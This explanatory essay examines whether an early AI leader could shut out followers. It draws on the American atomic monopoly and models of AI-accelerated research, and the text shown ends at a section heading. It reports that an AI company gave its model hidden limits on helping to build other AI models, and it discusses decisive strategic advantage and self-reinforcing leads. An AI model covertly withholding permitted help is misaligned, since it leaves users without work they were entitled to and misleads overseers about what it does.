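# The AI arms race and the argument that early leaders could shut out followers

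## What the argument claims

The AI arms race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some participants believe that whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI could keep everyone else from having it, much as the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, expressed this belief in a 2023 slide deck for investors, where it wrote that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the deck, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* reprints the sentence from TechCrunch's report.

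The claim comes from a pitch to investors, so it is not a neutral forecast. Anthropic wanted $5 billion over two years, and the prospect that followers would soon be shut out gave investors a reason to commit money at once. The sentence is also narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic wrote of "companies" and so did not predict a single winner. "Anyone" could mean only newcomers, or it could include established rivals such as OpenAI and Google. The first reading is fairly ordinary, since few firms have broken into the manufacture of large airliners either. Under the second, a handful of firms would hold an advantage that no other firm could ever match. The "subsequent cycles" begin around 2027, so evidence up to December 2026 can show whether the leaders have pulled away, but not yet whether the rest will fail to catch them.

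### Models, weights and compute

A model such as Claude consists of its weights, a vast set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its developer finds good values for them in a long training run, in which computers process enormous amounts of data, repeatedly measuring the model's errors and adjusting the weights slightly. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and most of it comes from specialised chips. According to the 2023 deck, Anthropic was planning a model that would take 10^25 arithmetical operations to train, on tens of thousands of chips, and cost a billion dollars to develop. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, had a peak speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, according to AIwire. At that speed, the training run would have occupied the whole machine for about 105 days.

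Copying a trained model costs far less than training one. The weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the file, so other people can use the model only through the maker's service, on terms the maker can change or withdraw. The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file and cannot take it back. Competitors can still copy some of a closed model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

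A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The leader is the company or state with the most capable AI, and followers are those trying to catch up. The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. Denial is any act by a leader that keeps followers from getting its advances or the means to match them, such as withholding a model or cutting off the supply of chips. In the strongest forms of the argument, the prize is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Anthropic described something similar in 2023, when it told investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

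### Four premises

With these terms the argument comes apart into four premises. The conclusion, that an early leader will shut everyone else out, needs all of them:

1. Someone reaches transformative AI first, by a margin that matters.
2. The lead lasts or grows.
3. The leader is able to deny followers the same advance.
4. The leader chooses to do so.

The argument assumes that there is a threshold at which the leader's position changes in kind, and that one developer will reach it well before the others. This is false if AI transforms the economy in small steps, or if several developers reach the threshold within weeks of one another. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, argues that there may be five, six or seven companies at the top, where people had expected one or two, because of open-weight models from China and spending by Google,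 Meta and SpaceX that does not depend on quick profits. However, that count is based on what the public can see. Companies can use a model internally before they release it, a practice known as internal deployment. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, estimates in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic finished training Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model of June 2026, more than two months before the public could use it. A tie among released models is therefore weaker evidence of a close race than it seems, because the race depends on the models companies have internally, which outsiders rarely see.

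The usual reason for expecting a lead to last is that AI increasingly helps to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work changed from people writing code on laptops in 2021, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing entire files. It also considers a further step, in which AI systems fully build their own successors. If the leader's model speeds up research more than the followers' models do, the lead is self-reinforcing. Evidence against this would be the followers' lag staying level or shrinking while AI does a growing share of the leaders' research.

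The gap between leader and follower can be measured in time or in capability, and the two measures can give different results. If capability on some measure doubles every six months, a follower six months behind has half the leader's capability. If AI speeds up everyone's research until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lag leaves the follower with one sixty-fourth. A steady lag in months would refute the claim that followers take longer and longer to reach the leader's earlier level, but the capability gap could still be growing.

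A leader can try to deny others the use of its model or the ability to build an equal one, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. The premise that a leader can deny others its advance is false if, despite leaders' determined efforts, followers reach the same level about as soon as they would have anyway. A partial test came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order nearly three weeks later. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign of how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government lifted the order only after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, so it may have got what it wanted.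 Three weeks is also far too short to show how long foreign developers would need to build an equal model.

The last premise, about the leader's choice, would be false if a company with a clear lead and the means to shut out its rivals kept selling its best model to everyone, including competitors, on ordinary terms. Big Technology argues that a company's best strategy depends on the size of its lead. A company with a long lead does best to sell access at a high price. If several companies are nearly level, they do better to sell products built on top of their models. A company with a narrow lead does best to keep its best model to itself and use it to build products that its rivals cannot yet match.

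This is a problem for the argument, because the company most able to shut others out has the least commercial reason to do so. But this reasoning treats a model mainly as something to sell. If the model can also speed up a competitor's research, the leader may lose more from the sale than it gains. A company can also sell a model while restricting how customers use it. Anthropic's terms of service, as quoted by Interconnects, forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models.

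Statements of intent are weak evidence here. In a July 2026 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disavowed hoarding and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". That same month, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies, fierce competitors, as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that makers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The warnings may be sincere, but they show that a leader can try to shut out followers through lawmakers while still selling its own model to everyone.

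Because the conclusion needs every premise, it is less likely than any of them. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That assumption matters because the premises support one another. A long lead gives a leader more time to organise denial, and successful denial lengthens the lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, described such a loop in a June 2026 post quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). In his account, the top lab allows itself to use its top model for frontier research while hindering others who try, so the frontier advances and the imbalance of power increases. Anyone who accepts the loop should put the later probabilities well above 70 per cent once the earlier premises are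 in place, though the later premises matter little to someone who doubts that the lead will last at all.

### The ladder

The German economist Friedrich List described a leader shutting out followers in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), where he wrote that anyone who has attained the summit of greatness "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". He meant Britain, which had built up its manufactures behind protective duties and restrictions on navigation and then preached free trade to countries that had not yet done the same. Ha-Joon Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) applied the image to today's rich countries. Britain protected its industries heavily from 1721 until about 1860, and the United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War, yet both later pressed poorer countries to do without such policies.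 By List's account, Britain's approach did not work very well. The French minister Villèle declined British advice to open the French market, and Britain's restrictions on imported grain and timber drove the continental countries and the United States to build up industries of their own.

In AI, Anthropic faced the same accusation in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with building large AI models. Anthropic said the limits were meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. After a day of protest, it agreed to make them visible. Lambert, in Interconnects, called the measure a market entrenchment tactic. Soon afterwards, a writer in The American Conservative, discussing Anthropic's campaign against distillation, referred to the company's "obvious desire to pull up the ladder behind itself".

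The comparison fits in that AI companies grew by using methods that other researchers had published freely, including the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017 and which underlies nearly all large language models. It fits less well in that List's Britain had to persuade other countries to give up their own tariffs, whereas the maker of a closed model can limit what that model does without anyone's consent. The comparison also can't establish a company's motive, because a company that sincerely fears careless competitors could adopt the same restriction as one that merely wants fewer competitors.

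### Companies and states

List and Chang wrote about nations, and the complaints of June 2026 were about a company. The argument about AI also has two versions, and people often switch between them. In the company version, a leading developer shuts other developers out of the market for advanced AI. In the state version, a government, most often that of the United States, uses its lead to keep other governments from getting comparable AI and so gains power over them. At the extreme, that government would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

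The state version therefore also depends on better AI translating into power over other states. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a paper from the American research institute RAND that separates two questions. The first is whether a decisive advantage is achievable. If proliferation rules this out, no single actor can use AI to dictate terms to the world. The second is whether technology controls can suppress a domestic or rival AI programme. If they cannot, actors can press ahead with dangerous development even when others hold back. A government could suppress such programmes and still gain no decisive advantage, for instance because its army was slow to adopt what its companies had built.

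Evidence for the company version of the argument need not support the state version, because the leaders, the followers and the means of denial all differ. If OpenAI overtook Anthropic, that would weaken the claim that a leading company can't be caught, but it would not change America's lead over China. If a Chinese developer matched the best American model and kept its weights closed, that would undermine the state version, but every small company in both countries might remain as shut out as before. A company can withhold its model, keep its methods secret and write restrictive terms of service, but it cannot forbid a competitor to buy chips. A government can do that, and it can also give orders to the leading company.

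According to Michael Froman in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Cody recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. A leading state's attempt to deny its technology to foreigners therefore also took the leading company's best products off the market at home.

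Lambert argues in Interconnects that a technology this powerful will never remain under the sole control of a private company, because governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open. If he is right, a company that came close to shutting out its competitors would face intervention by its own government, and the lasting question would be whether that government could shut out other governments. The comparison with the atomic bomb is relevant to that question because governments built the bomb and one of them tried to keep it to itself.

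## The atomic bomb as precedent

The closest historical parallel to the argument is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The United States built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme led by General Leslie Groves with British and Canadian help. At its peak, the project took 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP in a year. The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan three weeks later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In the four years between those first tests, the American government tried to keep the bomb from other countries by nearly every method now under discussion for AI, so the episode bears on all four premises.

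### The race with Germany

In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter that Albert Einstein had written with the physicist Leo Szilard and signed. According to *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco* (Adamson, 2017), the two men feared that Germany would get most of the world's known uranium and, with it, a monopoly over the power of fission. The idea that an early leader could shut out everyone else is therefore older than the bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission less than a year before the letter, and many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project did so because they thought Germany was ahead.

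In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it would have used labour and materials that other weapons needed. A smaller research effort continued, with Werner Heisenberg as its best-known physicist. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. This is hard to believe, because the German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the Manhattan Project had done in Chicago in December 1942.

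American investigators worked out most of this in late 1944 from papers captured in Strasbourg. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

The first premise, that someone gets the technology first by a margin that matters, was true of the bomb. But the United States had misjudged whom it was racing. Germany, its supposed rival, had dropped out in 1942, and the follower that mattered was an ally, the Soviet Union. The belief in a race probably brought the bomb forward by years, because Congress would hardly have paid for such a project in peacetime. The decision to build it wasn't foolish, since nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb in 1941, and wrongly assuming there was no race could have been catastrophic.

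### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

After the war, American officials made the opposite mistake and overestimated their lead. In April 1945 President Harry Truman's advisers had told him that the Russians might have atomic weapons within four years, which was nearly exact. Later forecasts were worse. According to Steury, the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA, predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. British intelligence came somewhat closer, forecasting January 1951.

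The analysts erred partly because they used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they credited the Soviet Union with at most a small pilot reactor, like the one in Chicago in December 1942, and concluded that a bomb before January 1950 was impossible. The timetable itself was nearly right. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the bomb followed two years and eight months later, almost exactly as long as the Americans had needed. But the analysts assumed too late a start, largely because they believed that denial was working.

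### Uranium

The United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy up the world's uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Groves first had researchers search tens of thousands of documents to locate the ore. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust secured the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, then the main source of rich ore. That December, Groves (1945) reported to the Secretary of War that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

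In the same letter, Groves wrote that complete control was impossible. He also considered the large low-grade deposits that a country might mine in ten years or more if it ignored the expense. The Trust nations controlled only 35 per cent of these, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. He discounted the Russian ore because probably nobody could extract it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin disregarded those costs, and Soviet geologists searched the whole country. East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied most of the early ore. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet Union was mining enough to supply enrichment on an industrial scale.

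The Soviet uranium shortage was nonetheless real. Steury notes that the best ore under American control was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 per cent. From April 1946 Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help produce uranium. The poor ore and the export restrictions must have made the Soviet Union's work harder, and perhaps slower, though there is no good measure of how much.

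American analysts had so much faith in the uranium ore monopoly that they misread the best evidence that it had failed. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun producing very pure metallic calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal, while the entire United States made only 3 to 5 tons of the calcium a year. Shipping manifests later showed three rail cars of it on their way to a Soviet uranium factory near Moscow. The analysts understood the figures, but they were sure that the Soviet Union didn't have that much ore, so they concluded that its programme must be going badly.

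### Secrecy and spies

Scientists tried secrecy before governments did. Smyth recounts in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that in spring 1939 Szilard and a few colleagues asked physicists to stop publishing on fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because an American journal had printed a letter submitted before everyone had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year. After it stopped, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, inferred from their absence that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

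Smyth's book was the American government's own account of the project. The government released it within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, partly to settle what the project's scientists could discuss. It left out the design of the bomb but described in general terms how the Americans had made the material for it, so a follower could learn which approaches were worth pursuing.

Spies supplied much of the rest. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, puts the yield of the first Soviet device at about 22 kilotons and thinks it may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb because of espionage. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could still have had a bomb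 by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. On that estimate, espionage saved the Soviets two or three years, and the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years with perfect security.

Even with perfect security, the Soviet Union would have had other sources of knowledge. Steury lists published information and the German scientists who worked for the Soviets after the war, some of them willingly. Any country that uses a new weapon in public also reveals that it works, and Steury gives particular weight to the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

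### Britain and the McMahon Act

The United States also shut out Britain, its closest partner. Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to exchange information on the bomb. At Hyde Park in September 1944 they agreed that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan unless both sides ended it. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how these agreements broke down. In November 1945 Truman signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information.

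The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, made this refusal law. It gave the government a monopoly on atomic energy and barred the exchange of technical information, even with allies. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the American programme, reports that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had never been told of the wartime agreements. At a White House meeting in April 1947, Admiral William Leahy said he knew of no existing agreement to share information, and Truman was certain that he had made none.

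But the United States, the leader, still needed uranium ore from Britain's share. Britain had paid for half the Congo ore and in July 1946 won half of new deliveries, which piled up unused in Britain while the American plants ran short. In January 1948 the two governments agreed that the United States would get most of the ore and Britain would get exchanges of information in nine areas, fewer than it wanted. Britain tested its own bomb on 3 October 1952, and the United States resumed cooperation on nuclear weapons in 1958, a year after Britain had begun testing hydrogen bombs.

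The McMahon Act may well have delayed Britain, which tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But Britain was also nearly bankrupt after the war and did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947, so it's hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the budget. Either way, the law gave the United States little security and strained an alliance it needed.

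### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. This offer to hand over a monopoly seems to count against the fourth premise, that a leader would try to shut others out, though its terms make this less clear. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place, while other countries would have to give up their own programmes, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament before controls, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all stocks within three months of ratification, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

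On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote was not final because, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their atomic bomb programs throughout the talks.

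American officials had a reason not to give up the bomb first. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* points out that the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces while Soviet troops, in Washington's view, threatened eastern Europe. Soviet distrust was also understandable. If the Soviet Union accepted the plan and it later collapsed, the United States would be the only country with bombs, or with experience of building them. An offer to share a technology can shut followers out if its terms lock in the leader's advantage, whatever the people making the offer intend.

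### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

For four years the United States could have used atomic weapons without fear of atomic retaliation. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, backed the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June.

Part of the explanation is that there were very few bombs. The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are estimates from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

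| Year | American weapons | Total American yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |

The early arsenal was weaker than even these numbers suggest. On 3 April 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission briefed Truman on what it had inherited. According to Hewlett and Duncan, its report was so secret that the number of bombs was left blank, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, supplied it aloud. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that had assembled them had broken up, and the soldiers who were to replace them had not finished training. The reactors that made plutonium were in a precarious state. Two weeks later Lilienthal warned that the Congo mine might have to close for a year while its owners sank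 a new shaft.

The bombs also needed aircraft and crews that could reach Soviet cities. According to *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), the decision to develop a strong atomic striking force came only at the end of 1947, and tight budgets then held the force back.

By 1949 the Air Force had a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of officers what it would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, assuming that every planned bomb reached its target. Even then, they did not expect the Soviet Union to capitulate. The attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, and it would make most Soviet people more willing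 to fight. The officers still valued the bomb as the only means of doing serious damage quickly and favoured using it early in a war, but it would have been one weapon in a long war against a country with a huge army.

The monopoly may have had less visible effects, such as deterring a Soviet attack on Western Europe. This is impossible to know, and CIA analysts at the time thought an attack was unlikely anyway.

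The United States did not try very hard to turn its nuclear monopoly into control over the Soviet Union. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening Moscow with war if it refused international control of atomic energy, but Truman's government never issued such an ultimatum. The episode therefore can't show what a more ruthless leader would have gained.

Timing also mattered. The American stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949. If the Soviet bomb had arrived in 1953, as the CIA thought most probable, the United States would have had about a thousand weapons and the Soviet Union none. Four years of monopoly did not give the United States dominance, but eight years might have. Whether a lead brings dominance depends largely on how fast the leader can turn it into usable power before the follower catches up, and the United States did this slowly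 in the 1940s.

Once the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons, a large American lead in numbers was worth much less. In 1960 the United States still had nearly twelve times as many weapons, 18,638 against an estimated 1,605, but even a small fraction of the Soviet arsenal could have destroyed the largest American cities. The American stockpile kept growing without restoring the freedom of action the country had in 1948. It peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

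### Later nuclear states and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Seven more countries followed the Soviet Union, including Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. The lags below run from the American test of 16 July 1945.

| State | First test | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 |
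| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 |
| Israel | none acknowledged; probably had a weapon by 1967 | about 22 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52.9 |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61.2 |

These lags don't measure how hard it was to catch up, because most of the countries started late. Britain took less than six years from its decision to its first test. China, a much poorer country, decided in January 1955 and tested a bomb less than ten years later, with Soviet help in the first few years. Building an arsenal could take several more years. CNDP India dates France's first four warheads to 1964, four years after the country's first test.

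The most durable means of denying other countries the bomb came from several leaders acting together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine countries have it. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

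The treaty was only one reason the bomb didn't spread further. Many countries never wanted the bomb or relied on an American promise of protection, and some gave up programmes under direct pressure. But the treaty is better evidence that denial can last than anything the United States tried alone. It also fits the weaker reading of Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, in which the leaders shut out only newcomers. The superpowers supported the treaty only after each had lost any hope of a monopoly.

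### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The scholars tended to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy, though military applications could produce one. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison is useful even if the two technologies are not much alike. It supplies examples of what not to do and concepts such as deterrence, which one proposal applies to AI by suggesting that rival states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The comparison also makes radical proposals respectable, since serious people once proposed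 putting all atomic energy under international control.

Most of the lessons Hatz collects about denial are discouraging for leaders. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet espionage that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas and have rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation. Boudreaux and colleagues took from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

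Hatz makes a good case for using the nuclear comparison as a source of ideas, but that case doesn't support using it to forecast. The argument that the first to build transformative AI will shut others out because the United States once had a nuclear monopoly works only if the two technologies are alike in the relevant respects. The review is also a poor guide to how many scholars reject the comparison outright, because it included only works that set out to learn something from the nuclear case.

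The bomb was a weapon with a single buyer, and it either worked or failed. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, cites work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on how slowly such technologies spread through an economy. A country's ability to absorb them often matters more than whether it invented them. This weakens the first premise, because the leader's position may not change on any single day. Denial is also more expensive with AI, because a company that withholds a model gives up revenue from every industry that might have used it, while a government that withholds a bomb gives up no sales.

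A nuclear test is also hard to hide. Within weeks of the Soviet test, American aircraft had collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters, and Truman announced the discovery on 23 September 1949. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent for the first AI that surpasses people in every field, and doubts that either side would know when the other had reached that point. The 1940s suggest that governments guess badly in such conditions. Americans wrongly feared that Germany was ahead, then thought the Soviet Union was further behind than it was. Followers learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, but a leading AI company that keeps its best model for internal use need not reveal that such a model is possible.

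Advanced chips are the usual counterpart to uranium, and American export controls target them. Chips are in one way easier to deny to a follower, because they come from a handful of extremely complicated factories. Uranium is widespread in the earth's crust, so a determined government could find more of it and pay to extract it from poor ore. But a follower might use many weaker chips in place of a few good ones, much as the Soviet Union used large quantities of low-grade ore. A forecaster who assumes the follower will balk at the cost would repeat Groves's mistake. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

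Training compute corresponds more closely to the plant that turns uranium into bomb material. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb reached Moscow in June 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one, largely because it had to build the reactors and factories to produce the plutonium. Each additional bomb then required several more kilograms. A follower that obtained a model's weights through theft or a leak could do without the training compute and make as many copies of the model as it liked. Hatz reports that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. This difference does the most damage to the third premise, because one security failure could undo years of successful denial.

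Who owns the technology also matters. Under the McMahon Act, the American government owned the material, the plants and the secrets, and could forbid scientists to discuss them. In AI, private companies lead, several of them at similar levels, and they compete for one another's staff and customers. Some developers release their weights to everyone. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with the state-imposed isolation of the Manhattan Project's scientists. To deny AI to foreigners, a government must first control companies whose interests differ from its own, as Washington had to do with its order to Anthropic in June 2026.

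The nuclear comparison understates an AI leader's prospects in one respect. AI models help to build their successors, so a lead in AI could compound in a way that a lead in bombs could not. Having atomic bombs did not help the United States design better ones, and its lead over the Soviet Union shrank from four years for the atomic bomb to three for the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design on 22 November 1955.

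## How a small lead in AI could widen

A company can improve its AI by spending more compute on it or by improving its software, which here means everything except the chips: the model's design, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished model. Companies now give a growing share of software research to their existing models, and this creates a feedback loop. A company trains a better model and uses it to write code, run experiments and sift through the results. This speeds up research, so the company finds improvements sooner and builds them into the next model, which is better at research than the last.

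*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people conclude from this loop that followers can never catch up. They argue that once AI systems do most or all AI research, the company with the best systems improves fastest, so even a small gap can only grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a fast enough acceleration. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, warns that an authoritarian regime with a "self-reinforcing lead in AI" could compound it into a major advantage in science and technology.

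A leader that uses its AI to speed up AI research will not necessarily widen its lead, because the follower can do the same. Whether the gap widens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and on whether the follower can use equally good research tools.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Economists have a standard way of describing how research turns into progress, known as semi-endogenous growth. Let A be the level of a company's AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful thinking. Let R be the research effort the company puts in each month. Then, with k as a constant:

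growth rate of A = k × R / A^(1/r)

The formula divides by A^(1/r) because software gets harder to improve as the easy improvements are used up. How quickly it gets harder depends on r, the returns to research, which is the number of times A doubles when a company doubles its total research to date. If r is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice the effort to improve by the same percentage. If r is 2, it takes only about 1.4 times the effort.

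While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. If AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R would rise in proportion to A, because better software would have the same effect as adding researchers. The growth rate would then be proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

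Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. That is impossible, so doublings must eventually start to take longer (r must fall below 1), but nobody knows how far AI could improve before then.

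Forethought also tries more realistic numbers, assuming that the first doubling of software takes a month once AI does all the research. With r at 0.7, the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Leading AI improves roughly that fast today with the help of ever more chips, so even a fizzle could bring a year of startling progress. With r at 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

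No company has fully automated AI development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

### A lag that stays at four months

If a follower repeats each of the leader's steps four months later and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.6 times as capable as the follower (2^(4/6)).

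Now suppose that progress accelerates and capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The growth equation gives this curve if improvements never become harder to find. When the leader is x months from T, its capability is 1/x and that of a follower four months behind is 1/(x + 4). The leader is therefore (x + 4)/x times ahead, which is 1.3 times with twelve months to go, 2 times with four and 5 times with one. Other accelerating curves can be steeper near the end. If r is 2, capability grows as 1/(T − t)², which squares each of these ratios and puts the leader 25 times ahead with one month to go.

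The lag in time has not changed. The follower reaches every level four months after the leader did, including whatever limit finally stops the acceleration, and the ratio is then back to 1. The loop gives the leader a large advantage for a few weeks or months, and the leader has to use that time to gain anything lasting. It might seek a military advantage, for example, or cut off the follower's supply of chips. If it only kept selling its models, the follower would catch up.

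If r is below 1, even the temporary advantage shrinks. Both companies slow down as improvements become harder to find, so four months of progress puts the leader ahead by less and less.

### A lag that grows

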